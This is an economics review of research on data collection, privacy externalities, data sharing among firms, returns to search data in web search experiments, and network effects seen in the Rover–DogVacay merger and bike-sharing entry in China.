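The hoarding problem concerns data already collected, whereas Cong and Mayer (2023), in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, asked how much data firms would collect. In their model, two platforms set prices and invest in data collection in the first period. In the second, the data improves their services and the platforms compete again for users, who can switch freely. Each user compares her own loss of privacy with what the platform pays her. She ignores her data's effect on the service other users get, on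 the platforms' incentive to invest and on market power, because her contribution to each is tiny.

When the platforms are alike, they collect too little data. Suppose that if two map services collected everyone's data, each service would be worth $3 more to each user and would charge $4 less while competing for the data. Each user would lose $3 worth of privacy, for a net gain of $4. But neither service collects any data, because it would have to compensate each user with $3 for data that would earn it only about $2 later.

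Forcing the map firms to share data makes this worse. With privacy costs set to zero, requiring each firm to share half its data halves investment and cuts the data available for each map by a quarter. If they must share everything, neither firm collects any data, because data that improves both maps equally gives neither firm an advantage it can charge for. That last result assumes that everybody always buys one of the two maps. A firm that could win over people who drive without a map would still have a reason to improve its own. Prüfer and Schottmüller found that sharing raises investment, but they treated data as a free by-product of use. A regulator considering a sharing rule therefore needs to know how much the firms spend to get the data.

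When one platform is much better at using data, users can instead give up too much of it. Each user's data adds to the leader's advantage, and the leader later charges more. Sharing data between the platforms can then help users by narrowing the gap. However, the case for over-collection is weaker than the case for under-collection, because users in this model lose from concentration only if the smaller platform has strong network effects. In the paper's main welfare comparison, an extra user makes the smaller platform more valuable but adds nothing to the larger one. *Data Sharing and Market Power with Two-Sided Platforms*, by Kirpalani and Philippon, also finds over-sharing, but for a different reason. Shoppers who reveal more about themselves make it easier for a marketplace to copy its merchants' products, and they ignore the power this gives the marketplace over merchants.

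Competition doesn't solve the problem if firms can trade data. In Cong and Mayer's model, the stronger platform buys the weaker one's data, never the reverse. Both profit because unequal rivals compete less on price. Consent rules have no effect there because platforms add whatever they pay for data to their prices. Such rules may matter more in other markets. Cong and Mayer cite Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), who show that opt-in privacy rules can entrench monopolies.

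Cong and Mayer proposed a "user union" that pays members to share data when firms collect too little and charges them for sharing when firms collect too much. In the example of the two maps, if compensating users were the firms' only cost of collecting data, a $1 reward funded by a $1 membership fee would close the gap between $2 and $3. In the model, the union never leaves users worse off, because it is designed to benefit them and can choose to do nothing. A real union would have to estimate the right reward and recruit members who could get the better map without paying the fee.

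### Why data is cheap when a neighbour sells

Users in Cong and Mayer's model lose privacy only by sharing their own data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where one person's data also reveals information about someone else. In its model, a firm tries to predict each user's characteristics, and the information it gains about her is measured by how much its average squared error falls.

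Suppose a map company wants to predict the habits of two neighbours, Ann and Ben, whose habits have a correlation of 0.89. Eliminating all the error in its predictions about either of them would be worth $100 to the company and would cost that person $200, so it would be best if neither sold their data.

1. Ann's data alone would remove 50 per cent of the error about her and 40 per cent of the error about Ben. That is worth $90 to the company, but Ann wants at least $100.
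2. If Ben sells, the company removes 40 per cent of the error about Ann whatever she does. Her own data would raise that to 62.5 per cent. Selling therefore costs her only another 22.5 per cent of $200, or $45.
3. Ben is in the same position. The company pays each of them $45, gains $125 from the two sets of data and makes a profit of $35.
4. Each neighbour loses $125 in privacy and receives $45, a net loss of $80.

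The company pays less for two people's data than it would for one's. In general, when both sell, the price for each is

v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation and v is what a user loses from being perfectly predictable, in the same units as the price. Here ρ² is 0.8 and v is $200. As ρ approaches 1, the price falls to a sixth of v. It would fall almost to zero if each person's data were nearly free of noise.

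If Ann and Ben each expected the other to refuse, both would turn down $45. The model assumes that the company gets the outcome it prefers, but two neighbours who talked could agree to refuse and prevent the sale. Millions of strangers can't easily do that, which is an argument for something like a user union.

Agreement is even harder when people value privacy differently. If being fully known would cost Ann $50 and Ben $300, Ann sells her data for $25 and the company doesn't need Ben's. Ben loses $120 and receives nothing, and he can't prevent it by refusing to sell. Ann, Ben and the company are together $55 worse off. Ben could lose even if he didn't mind being watched, because a company that learns from Ann how much people like her will pay can raise his price.

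A tax high enough to stop such sales would also stop useful ones. Acemoglu and colleagues proposed that a trusted intermediary remove from Ann's data whatever it reveals about Ben. They said the company would still learn as much as before about those who do sell, but that can't be true when people are this alike. Data that revealed nothing about Ben could remove at most 20 per cent of the error about Ann, compared with 50 per cent before. The company would gain at most $20 and Ann would lose half as much, which is still better than the $55 loss.

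### Would a second map help?

Ann and Ben might use different maps, each of which learns only from its own users and applies what it learns only to them. The next table compares this with both using the same map, when being fully known would cost each neighbour $80 and when it would cost $200. It leaves out the value of the maps themselves.

| Cost of being fully known | Maps | Paid to each user | Each user's net loss | Firms' total profit | Total surplus |
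|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | One | $18 | $32 | $89 | $25 |
| $80 | Two, separate data | $40 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $200 | One | $45 | $80 | $35 | −$125 |
| $200 | Two, separate data | no sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the cost is $80, the data is worth more to the company than privacy is to the neighbours. A second map more than doubles what the neighbours receive but lowers total surplus, because each company predicts less well. When the cost is $200, a second map prevents the harm, because neither company would pay the $100 its user wants. If the two maps pooled their data, the harm could return, because Ben's data would again help predict Ann. Keeping the data separate, which limited quality in the earlier examples, protects the neighbours here.

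These gains must be weighed against any benefit Ann and Ben get from using the same map. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition can reduce total surplus when it splits up users who would be better off on the same service. If the benefit of sharing a service is large enough, competition can instead lead everybody to one service on efficient terms, because they could all leave for the other. More competition therefore corrects the error in some markets and worsens it in others.

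### Buyers who gain nothing by outbidding one another

Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* explained why competition among data brokers may not raise the price people get for their data. Suppose an advertiser would pay $10 for a user's location history and use it in ways that cost the user $2. If she could sell it only once, rival brokers would bid the price up to $10. But she can sell the same records to all of them. Once two brokers hold the records, competition drives the resale price to zero, so a second broker has nothing to gain by bidding. The first broker can therefore pay her only the $2 that covers her loss, resell the records for $10, and keep $8.

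If the advertiser's use of the data instead benefits the user by $2, competition helps her, because a lone broker would charge her $2 to pass the data on and a rival would undercut that fee.

Brokers may also collect different kinds of data, each acting as a local monopsony, the only buyer of the kind it collects. Suppose that revealing either her location or her purchases would cost a user $1, but revealing both would cost her $3. If two brokers each buy one kind, each must pay $2, because selling one kind adds $2 to her harm when she also sells the other. She receives $4 in total and gains $1. A single broker buying both would pay only $3, leaving her with no gain. A merger would therefore hurt her even though each kind of data already had only one buyer.

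An exclusive contract would restore the bidding for her location history and give her the full $10. This is a problem for Jones and Tonetti's proposal, because data does the most good when every firm can use it, but consumers who can sell it to every firm may earn very little.

Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, found a similar pattern in markets where platforms serve a user and sell her data to a third-party buyer. As more platforms enter, total surplus rises and the buyer gains, but the user may not. A ban on selling her data is best for her only if every platform can cover its costs without selling it. Otherwise some platforms would leave, and she does better with a minimum privacy standard.

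### Sharing records among insurers

Pooled data looks better in *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020), which concerns firms such as insurers and lenders that judge one customer partly by another's record. If Alice and Bob have similar habits, an insurer can learn about Alice from Bob's accidents, so her own record matters less and she takes less care. If they have only an icy road in common, Bob's accidents help the insurer tell bad luck from bad driving. Alice's record then matters more, so she takes more care, though the extra care is a burden to her.

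When several firms compete and can freely choose what they pay or charge customers, sharing all records among them raises consumer welfare, whether the data links people by their traits or by their circumstances. If firms can't adjust their terms, the effect depends on the type of link. The result has little bearing on services that must spend money to gather data, because firms in this model receive the records automatically when customers sign up.

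### When AI output becomes training data

Data can also lose value because of how people produce it. A driver who follows an app's suggested route adds little new information to the app's data, while one who tries a back road may find a quicker way. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) applies this idea to businesses choosing between human labour and AI systems that learn from a common record of past work. The AI is often more productive because it can use the whole record, but for the same reason its work adds less new information. Each business considers its own costs and ignores how its choice affects the record that future AI will learn from.

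Businesses use too much AI when AI companies compete until price equals cost, or when there are three companies that look only at current profit. In both cases, a tax would raise total surplus. A monopolist that plans ahead charges more, partly because it has no competitors and partly to protect the data its future products need. In the paper's simulation, its price is too high, so the best policy is to subsidize the businesses that buy AI, starting at about 11 per cent of the price and falling to about 3 per cent. The monopolist captures part of the subsidy by raising its price. These policies are judged by total surplus, so the result doesn't show that AI's customers would prefer a monopoly.

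The calibration assumes that AI's own information is 8 per cent as precise as a human's. That figure comes from a 2023 experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures made by its previous version, so it is a poor guide to the AI systems of 2026. According to the paper, reasoning models may add more information, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go entirely by playing itself. If AI improves the common record, the model implies that it should be subsidised even in a competitive market.

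### When better data is the harm

The earlier comparison of one map with five, which followed Williamson, treated all extra data as a benefit that could offset a higher price. But if Ann's and Ben's separate maps merged, and being fully known would cost each neighbour $200, the merged company would predict both of them far better, earn $35 and leave them $160 worse off. Its better data couldn't count in the merger's favour, because that data would cause the harm.

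A low price for data doesn't show how much users value their privacy. Ann accepts $45 while losing $125, but people with nothing to hide would also sell cheaply. So even if the company replies that its users sold their data willingly and for little money, an authority would need other evidence of how much the loss of privacy harms them.

A monopolist has a reason to limit harmful data only if the data also harms the monopolist. The AI monopolist is harmed because a worse record weakens its future products, but the map company profits from what it learns about the neighbours. How the company uses the data also matters a great deal. A dominant map company may have a good defence for using Ben's location history in its traffic forecasts but none for using it to predict his habits.

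## 2014 to 2026: what more data is worth in web search

A merged map company can defend its size on the grounds of better traffic forecasts only if extra data still improves them. Economists have measured how much extra data improves a service most thoroughly in web search, where companies log what people type and which results they click. The click-through rate, the share of searches that end in a click on the top result, is a standard but rough measure of quality. Search is also unusually concentrated, with Google handling about 90 per cent of searches worldwide.

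Google's critics argue that smaller search engines can't improve without more users and can't attract more users without improving. Microsoft told the European Commission that getting enough data for an effective search engine would be a significant barrier to entry, according to *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025). The UK Competition and Markets Authority called this a "catch 22" in 2020 because it expected that helping people switch would achieve little until smaller engines had more search data. Google responds that its results are better, that users can switch with one click and that more data brings only modest returns, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026).

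Both sides could be right. If results for a phrase improve quickly over its first thousand searches and slowly after that, a lack of data could keep out a newcomer without holding back an established rival such as Microsoft's Bing.

### Estimates from search logs

Researchers can estimate what data is worth by studying what happens when a company deletes it. Companies such as Yahoo once cut how long they kept data on individual users to 90 days. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found no change in how often people clicked, as Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) report in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*. Old records about individuals may therefore add little to a large search engine's results. The same may not be true for a newcomer, which would have far less data than Yahoo collected in 90 days.

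Comparing popular searches with rare ones can be misleading, because popular ones are often easier. Anybody who types "facebook" wants one particular site. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by following queries that were new to the search engines it studied. Some of these queries accumulated between 1,000 and 2,000 clicks within a year. As data accumulated, ranking quality improved by 2 to 3 per cent, fastest at the start. New web pages didn't explain the improvement, which came mostly from the engines moving the best existing pages to the top.

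He and colleagues also found that a search engine can use data on old queries to answer new ones. For example, people who search for "bike won't shift" may click on the same repair page as people who search for "derailleur stuck". The engine can treat the two queries as related, even if it has seen one of them only once. An engine with more data can make more of these connections.

Schäfer and Sapi (2020) found in *Learning from Data and Network Effects* that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz (2018) had already found in *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality* that personal information greatly speeds up this improvement. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) concluded that having more data on each user makes learning across users more efficient, so studies that ignore personal histories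 may underestimate the advantages of scale.

Suppose two people search for "jaguar", and one clicks on a car dealer and the other on a zoo. If the search engine has a history showing that the first person has been shopping for cars, it can show dealers to similar users and animals to the rest. Without users' histories, it has only two conflicting clicks. A rival that received anonymized search logs would probably gain less from them than the company that collected them, because it couldn't connect each click to a user's history.

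### Taking data away from a small search engine

These studies relied on data that search engines already had. Klein and colleagues instead varied the amount of data in an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz sorted a week of queries from its German users into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 queries from each. Cliqz then used the same algorithm to produce results for these queries with twelve different amounts of click data, from 0.1 per cent of what it had to all of it.

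| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the results for 493 of the queries, without knowing which search engine had produced them. For the three most popular groups of queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20 per cent of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the two least popular groups, which made up 74 per cent of searches, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all its data, and its results were much worse than Google's.

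The experiment may overstate how much losing data harms results for rare queries. To simulate having 90 per cent of the data, the researchers multiplied the number of clicks on each result by 0.9 and rounded down, so a page with 1,000 clicks kept 900, but a page with one click lost it. Removing a random tenth of Cliqz's clicks would have left nine out of ten single-click pages unchanged. But Klein and colleagues pointed out that a search engine with less data would in practice also have a less well-trained algorithm, an effect their experiment leaves out.

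Whether a query is rare depends on the size of the search engine. If people type a phrase once in every ten million searches, an engine that handles ten million searches a week receives it once a week, while an engine a thousand times as large receives it a thousand times. The larger engine has plenty of evidence about what those people want, and the smaller one has almost none. Allcott and colleagues found that even on Bing, 38.7 per cent of searches over a year were for queries that people entered fewer than 100 times. A search engine can therefore match Google on the most popular queries and still often disappoint its users.

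Klein and colleagues concluded that data sharing is necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient. Their experiment is good evidence that more data would have helped Cliqz, a very small search engine that announced its closure shortly afterwards. But they only took data away from Cliqz, so they couldn't tell whether adding data would have brought it up to Google's level. They also didn't measure how much Bing, which already had far more data than Cliqz, would gain.

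### Paying Google users to try Bing

Better results help a search engine compete only if people notice them and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this with American desktop users recruited from an online survey panel in March and April 2024. The 2,354 participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The main analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96 per cent of participants used Google for most of their searches.

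The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked users to choose Google or Bing and helped them set it up | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked users to choose | 22% |
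| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back | 40% |

(The switch bonus figure leaves out users whose Bing pages the researchers altered, as described below.)

Only 1.2 per cent of Google users switched to Bing when they had to choose. Most of them evidently use Google because they think it is better, not because switching is a nuisance. Of the small number of Bing users in the study, 14 per cent switched to Google.

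When offered $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent of Google users did so. When the payments ended and they had to choose, 33 per cent of those who had switched stayed with Bing. They faced the same choice as the active choice group, but they had now tried Bing. In an exit survey, 66 per cent of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it.

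The default change group shows how much inattention matters. Many of its members kept using Bing long after the two days were over. When the researchers asked why, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38 per cent said they preferred Bing.

These results help explain why Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. Most people would choose Google anyway, but the default keeps them from finding out whether they would like another search engine. The default engine also receives the clicks that help it improve. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, by the legal scholar Erik Hovenkamp (2023), analyzes default contracts using a model in which search algorithms improve with use and defaults create switching costs.

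Bing faces a catch-22 that is mainly about experience. People don't try it because they think it is worse, and they think so partly because they haven't tried it. Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, with almost no effect on global market shares over the following year and a half. Klein and colleagues took that as a sign that a better algorithm isn't enough without more data. It could also be that people who never opened Bing didn't know it had improved.

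### How much do users care about better results?

For some of the Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing, a browser extension deliberately made Bing worse by reversing the order of the results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, and users gave Bing lower ratings. Their ratings suggest that, before trying Bing, they had expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

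Yet the reversal reduced Bing's share of their searches by only 3.4 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance, though the loss could be as large as 9 points within the margin of error. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the reversed results bothered users about as much as losing 2 cents every two weeks, or 13 cents at the upper end of the margin of error. Users may have lost more than they realized, because people who never see the best page can't know it was missing.

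This is a bad sign for competition in search, because users who don't leave when results get worse give a search engine little reason to improve them. The experiment tested this only on people who had just moved to Bing, but Google's internal experiments, made public in its US antitrust case, suggested the same thing.

The researchers also removed most ads from Bing's pages for some users, again with no clear effect on how much they used Bing. If people barely respond to ads, a rival can't win many users by showing fewer. But the estimate is imprecise, and a fault in the extension may have affected some users in this group.

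### What Google's data would add to Bing

To measure returns to data, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 queries on Bing for a year, starting when each query first appeared in Bing's recent records. They counted a change in clicks only if it came from a change in the top result, because clicks can also change when people's reasons for searching change. For example, people who search for a news story on the day it breaks may want to read about it, while those who search a month later may only want to check a date.

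They then fitted the formula

click-through rate = a + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where n is the number of earlier searches for the same query, a is the click-through rate when n is 1, and β sets the size of the gains from data. If θ is 0, every search adds the same amount. As θ approaches 1, every doubling of the data adds the same amount. The estimates were 0.0056 for β and 0.95 for θ, which is close to the doubling rule. Going from 10 searches to 20 adds about 0.45 percentage points to the click-through rate, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds about 0.65. Ten more searches are therefore worth nearly 500 times as much to a query with 10 searches as to one with 10,000.

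Allcott and colleagues predicted that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. That is 13 more clicks on the top result per thousand searches, about a twelfth of the number Bing lost when the extension reversed the order of Bing's results.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how quality changes when users are divided among search engines. Suppose every engine uses Bing's technology, has the same number of users and keeps its data separate.

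| Equal search engines | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 24.8% |
| 5 | 24.0% |
| 100 | 21.6% |

(The calculation assumes that a single engine would have nine times as much data as Bing, since Bing's share in the researchers' model is 11 per cent. That makes the top figure slightly higher than their own prediction for Bing with Google's data.)

If five search engines split the data, their click-through rate would be only 1.5 percentage points lower than that of one engine with all of it, so data does little to justify a search monopoly if the alternative is a handful of large firms. With a hundred engines, the loss would be nearly 4 points. Extended further still, the formula gives a newcomer with a thousandth of Bing's data a click-through rate of about 18.6 per cent, 5 points below Bing's. A lack of data therefore handicaps a company like Cliqz much more than it does Microsoft.

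These calculations depend on strong assumptions. The researchers assumed that extra data on a query affects clicks only by changing which results people see and in what order. They estimated returns from new queries and applied them to all queries, including some far more popular than any in the sample. The main estimates also leave out what a search engine learns from similar queries, although including this gave similar results. Averages can also hide large differences between searches. If sharing greatly improved one search in ten and left the rest unchanged, the average would barely move, but users might still value the change.

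Outside studies give the estimates some support. Data from He and colleagues imply that the click-through rate rises by about 2 percentage points when the number of searches goes from 300 to 1,900, compared with 1.5 points from the formula. Schäfer and Sapi's work on Yahoo implies that the rate rises by 3 to 5 points when searches go from one to 5,000, compared with 6.1 from the formula.

### Less concentration can make users worse off

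Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to estimate how different policies would affect Google, Bing and their users. In their model, 34 per cent of users never reconsider which search engine they use. The typical user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, but preferences vary widely. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31 per cent of Google users' searches, while an offer of $25 raised that to only 74 per cent.

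| Scenario | Google's share | HHI | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 88.9% | 8,026 | |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | 6,331 | +$5.92 |
| Everybody has to choose | 89.1% | 8,058 | +$5.47 |
| Chrome users have to choose | 87.6% | 7,828 | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | 5,000 | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | 6,162 | +$0.06 |
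| Google shares its data | 88.9% | 8,026 | +$0.01 |

(The HHI figures follow from the market shares and count only Google and Bing.)

If users were attentive, well informed and able to switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent and consumers would gain about $6 a year each. Nearly all of that gain would go to people who prefer Google but use Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default. Making everybody choose a search engine would therefore bring most of the benefit, even though it would leave the market slightly more concentrated.

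Making Bing the default everywhere would reduce concentration the most, but it would also harm consumers the most. The HHI would fall by about 3,000 points, while users would lose an average of $73 a year because many of them strongly prefer Google but would never get around to switching back. In estimating this loss, the researchers capped the value of a user's preference at $25 for two weeks, the most they had offered anyone. With a cap of $50, the average loss would be $110 a year.

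A choice screen that appears after two weeks of Bing avoids most of this harm. People have time to find out whether they like Bing, and those who don't can leave without having to remember to. The calculation assumes that people go through this every six years, when they replace their computer. An immediate choice screen would achieve much less, because most people would choose Google without trying anything else. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers noted that choice screens in the European Union had cost Google less than 2 percentage points of market share.

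In the model, sharing Google's data with Bing has almost no effect on Google's market share. The data improves Bing's results only slightly, users respond weakly to better results, and most Google users never see the improvement. Even if all users were attentive and well informed, sharing would lower Google's share by less than half a percentage point. The effect remains small when the researchers assume the strongest response to quality that their evidence allows.

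### What the estimates leave out

These calculations don't include advertisers. If Google and Bing each had half the market, they might compete harder for advertisers, charge them less, and invest more in quality. Allcott and colleagues considered such benefits likely, so $73 a year doesn't measure the full effect of making Bing the default.

The model also assumes that quality changes only with the amount of data, so quality stays close to today's level. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory, however, data sharing helps mainly by giving both firms a reason to keep investing. A two-month experiment can't show whether Google and Microsoft would build much better search engines over ten years, or whether new companies would enter. Google might also respond to a sharing rule by changing its design to protect its lead.

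The experiment covered only desktop computers, which accounted for 55 per cent of web traffic in 2023. Switching may be harder on phones. Participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The model also includes only Google and Bing. A SparkToro and Datos study that counted searches on 41 sites, including shops, social networks and AI tools, found that Google had 73.7 per cent of American desktop searches in late 2025 (PPC Land, 2026).

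Several of the researchers have ties to the companies they studied. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Matthew Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft also supplied the search logs, but the researchers said it had no right to review the paper. Their conclusions don't consistently favour either company. Google would welcome the finding that sharing its data achieves little, while Microsoft would welcome the finding that many people like Bing once they try it.

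### Borrowing a leader's suggestions

A small search engine can also buy query suggestions from a larger one. Lei and colleagues studied a Chinese mobile app that suggests ways to complete a query as people type, a feature used by about 100 million people a month. The app combined its own suggestions with ones it bought from a leading Chinese search engine. For 108 days in 2021, the researchers studied more than 2.3 million users and removed the bought suggestions for half of them.

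Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less often than the others. They pressed the search button 5.7 per cent more, presumably because the suggestions were less useful, but they didn't search less overall. Lei and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85 per cent, so clicks on the top result fell by less than 1 per cent.

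The drop in clicks on suggestions also shrank over time, from 8 to 9 per cent in the first three weeks to about 4 per cent by the end. Without the leader's suggestions, people clicked more on the app's own, and the app learned from those clicks. The loss was smaller for queries that the same person had entered before or that many other people had entered, which fits both within-user and across-user learning. The app might have recovered faster if it had removed the leader's suggestions for everybody, because it would have learned from all its users instead of only the 1.2 million in the experiment.

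Most of the loss came from popular topics, whereas Cliqz needed more data mainly for rare queries. Suggestions are guesses about what many people are looking for, so the leader's knowledge of current trends may be especially useful for popular topics.

Lei and colleagues warned that relying on a leader can slow a smaller company's own learning. The app received finished suggestions without the clicks behind them, and couldn't readily use them to train its own algorithm. Pooled search logs would give a small company data to learn from, so a regulator who wants to help small search engines should consider whether they would receive logs or only finished suggestions. However, after sixteen weeks the app's users were still clicking more with the leader's suggestions than without them, so the experiment doesn't show that the app would have been better off on its own.

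In a second experiment, which lasted one day and involved about 250,000 users, removing the leader's suggestions reduced clicks by 6.4 per cent, while moving them further down the list reduced clicks by 3.6 per cent. By moving them down, the app could therefore keep some of the benefit of the leader's data while collecting more clicks on its own suggestions.

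## 2017 to 2026: what happened when platforms merged or gained a rival

Researchers can pay people to try Bing, as Allcott and colleagues did, but they can't merge two search engines to see whether users end up better off. Economists have instead measured network effects by studying cases where companies bought their closest rivals or entered cities where their rivals operated.

Network effects are hard to measure because platforms grow for many reasons. Farronato, in *Debunking the Myth of Network Effects*, gives the example of Amazon's Prime Day, when more buyers and sellers than usual turn up and trade more. The discounts cause the extra trade, but it could easily be mistaken for a network effect. A merger can make network effects easier to measure because it can suddenly give a platform many more users for reasons unrelated to local demand. A rival's arrival also helps if the rival enters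 some cities and not others.

### Rover buys DogVacay

Rover and DogVacay were American websites where dog owners could find and pay local pet-sitters. In March 2017 Rover, the largest such platform, announced it was buying DogVacay, its closest competitor. By early July it had closed DogVacay and invited its users to move to Rover. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2022) examines bookings for overnight stays on both platforms before and after the merger.

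Owners usually want a sitter nearby, so each area is almost a separate market. In 2016 Rover had 54 per cent of the business in the average zip code. The merger typically increased the number of Rover users by 550 per cent where Rover's share had been below 10 per cent, but by only 14 per cent where it had been above 90 per cent.

Rover and DogVacay each kept about 20 per cent of what owners paid, and Rover's commission didn't jump after the merger. Any change in bookings therefore reflects the larger pool of users and the loss of DogVacay, not a higher fee. For the same reason, the case can't show what Rover might charge after a longer period without a close rival.

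### When one platform is better than two

A single platform lets every owner reach every sitter, but it removes platform differentiation, which matters because tastes differ and some people preferred the platform that closed. DogVacay, for instance, let owners meet a sitter before confirming a booking, and Rover had no such option.

Farronato and colleagues weighed these against each other in a simple model. Owners are spread evenly along a line of length one, with Rover at one end and DogVacay at the other. An owner at distance d from a platform gets a benefit of v(s) − d from using it, where s is the platform's share of users and v(s) is the value of a platform of that size.

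1. If the platforms are equal, owners use the nearer one. Their distances run from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25, so the average owner gets v(0.5) − 0.25.
2. If DogVacay closes and everybody moves to Rover, distances run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. The average owner gets v(1) − 0.5.
3. One platform is therefore better on average only if v(1) − v(0.5) is greater than 0.25.

Suppose the full length of the line is worth $20 a booking. The average owner then gains from the merger only if doubling the platform's size is worth more than $5. If it is worth $6, Rover's existing users gain $6 each. DogVacay's users also get the $6, but the platform they use is now $10 further from them on average, so they lose an average of $4. The average gain across all owners is $1, even though DogVacay's users, who are half of the total, are worse off as a group.

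The condition assumes that Rover stays at its end of the line. If it moved to the middle, perhaps by adopting some of DogVacay's features, the average distance would remain 0.25 and any network effect would make the merger worthwhile. But Rover's design stayed the same, the researchers wrote in ProMarket.

Nobody can observe v directly, so the researchers looked for a pattern across areas. When Rover starts with a share s, users lose s(1 − s) from reduced variety after the merger and gain v(1) − sv(s) − (1 − s)v(1 − s) from greater size. Both the loss and the gain are small where one platform already has nearly all the users. So if the gain exceeds the loss, bookings should rise most in areas that the two platforms had split evenly.

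### Who gained and who left

Farronato and colleagues sorted areas into five groups by Rover's market share in 2016. They matched each area in the lower four groups with one where Rover already had more than 80 per cent of the market and a similar number of sitters had been active. They then compared how bookings changed in the two areas in each pair.

Rover's existing customers gained from the newcomers. In areas where Rover had started with less than 20 per cent of the market, these customers made 26 per cent more bookings than their counterparts in the comparison areas. Where Rover had started with 20 to 60 per cent, they made about 17 per cent more. This is good evidence of a network effect, since bookings rose most where the most users arrived. The increase came from owners looking for sitters more often, while the share of requests that ended in a booking stayed about the same.

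From August to December 2017, DogVacay's customers made about 30 per cent fewer bookings than Rover customers who had booked similarly in 2016 and whose platform grew by a similar amount.

For the market as a whole, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bookings rose slightly in evenly split areas, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. In areas where Rover started with a share below 40 per cent, bookings fell by about 7.5 per cent, a result that was only marginally significant. People who had never used either platform fared no better after the merger, so existing customers' habits don't fully explain the lack of a gain.

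Many DogVacay customers seem to have left because of their ties to particular sitters. About half of all bookings in 2016 were between an owner and a sitter who had dealt with each other before. Owners with a regular sitter were especially likely to stop booking, but they were more likely to stay if that sitter moved to Rover. Some owners couldn't find their old sitter on Rover, while others probably had the sitter's phone number and arranged stays directly.

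An owner who leaves the platform and pays the same sitter directly hasn't lost much, since the owner gives up booking protection but avoids the commission. If DogVacay's customers did this, bookings on the platform would understate how well they were doing, and the merger may have helped owners more than the flat total suggests. But the records end in January 2018, too early to show whether Rover later raised its fees or stopped improving.

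DogVacay's bookings had also begun to fall in the two months before the merger was announced, and it was reportedly struggling to keep up with Rover's fundraising. Even without the merger, the market may not have had two healthy platforms for long.

### A second bike-sharing company

Cao, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Market Expanding or Market Stealing*, studied the arrival of a competitor instead. The company ofo rented out bicycles in Chinese cities through a phone app. Its bikes had no docking stations, so riders left them wherever they finished, and each trip supplied a bike to the next person nearby. Its main rival, Mobike, later entered 59 of the cities where ofo had started first, but had not entered another 23 by September 2017.

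The researchers compared ofo's business in the two groups of cities before and after Mobike arrived. They estimated that Mobike's entry increased ofo's trips by 40.8 per cent. Fewer of ofo's existing customers remained active, but new customers more than made up for the loss. ofo also put more bikes on the streets, and each bike made more trips a day.

Mobike entered bigger and richer cities first, where ofo might have grown faster anyway. Cao and colleagues allowed growth to differ by type of city, and found no sign that ofo's trips were already diverging from those in other cities in the three weeks before Mobike arrived. They got similar results when they predicted each entry date from Mobike's fundraising and the city's characteristics, to exclude entries prompted by ofo's local success.

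A competitor could bring ofo more business because most riders used both apps and took whichever bike was closer. If each company has a bike within a short walk half the time, independently of the other, a person with one app finds a bike on 50 per cent of attempts and a person with both finds one on 75 per cent. More people then think it worth looking, and some of them end up on ofo's bikes.

ofo could have added those bikes itself, but Cao and colleagues argued that the cost of placing and maintaining each extra bike rises as a fleet grows, so two companies could expand more cheaply than one. Mobike's advertising may also have made people more aware of bike-sharing. In the researchers' model, that could explain the extra trips but not why each bike was used more.

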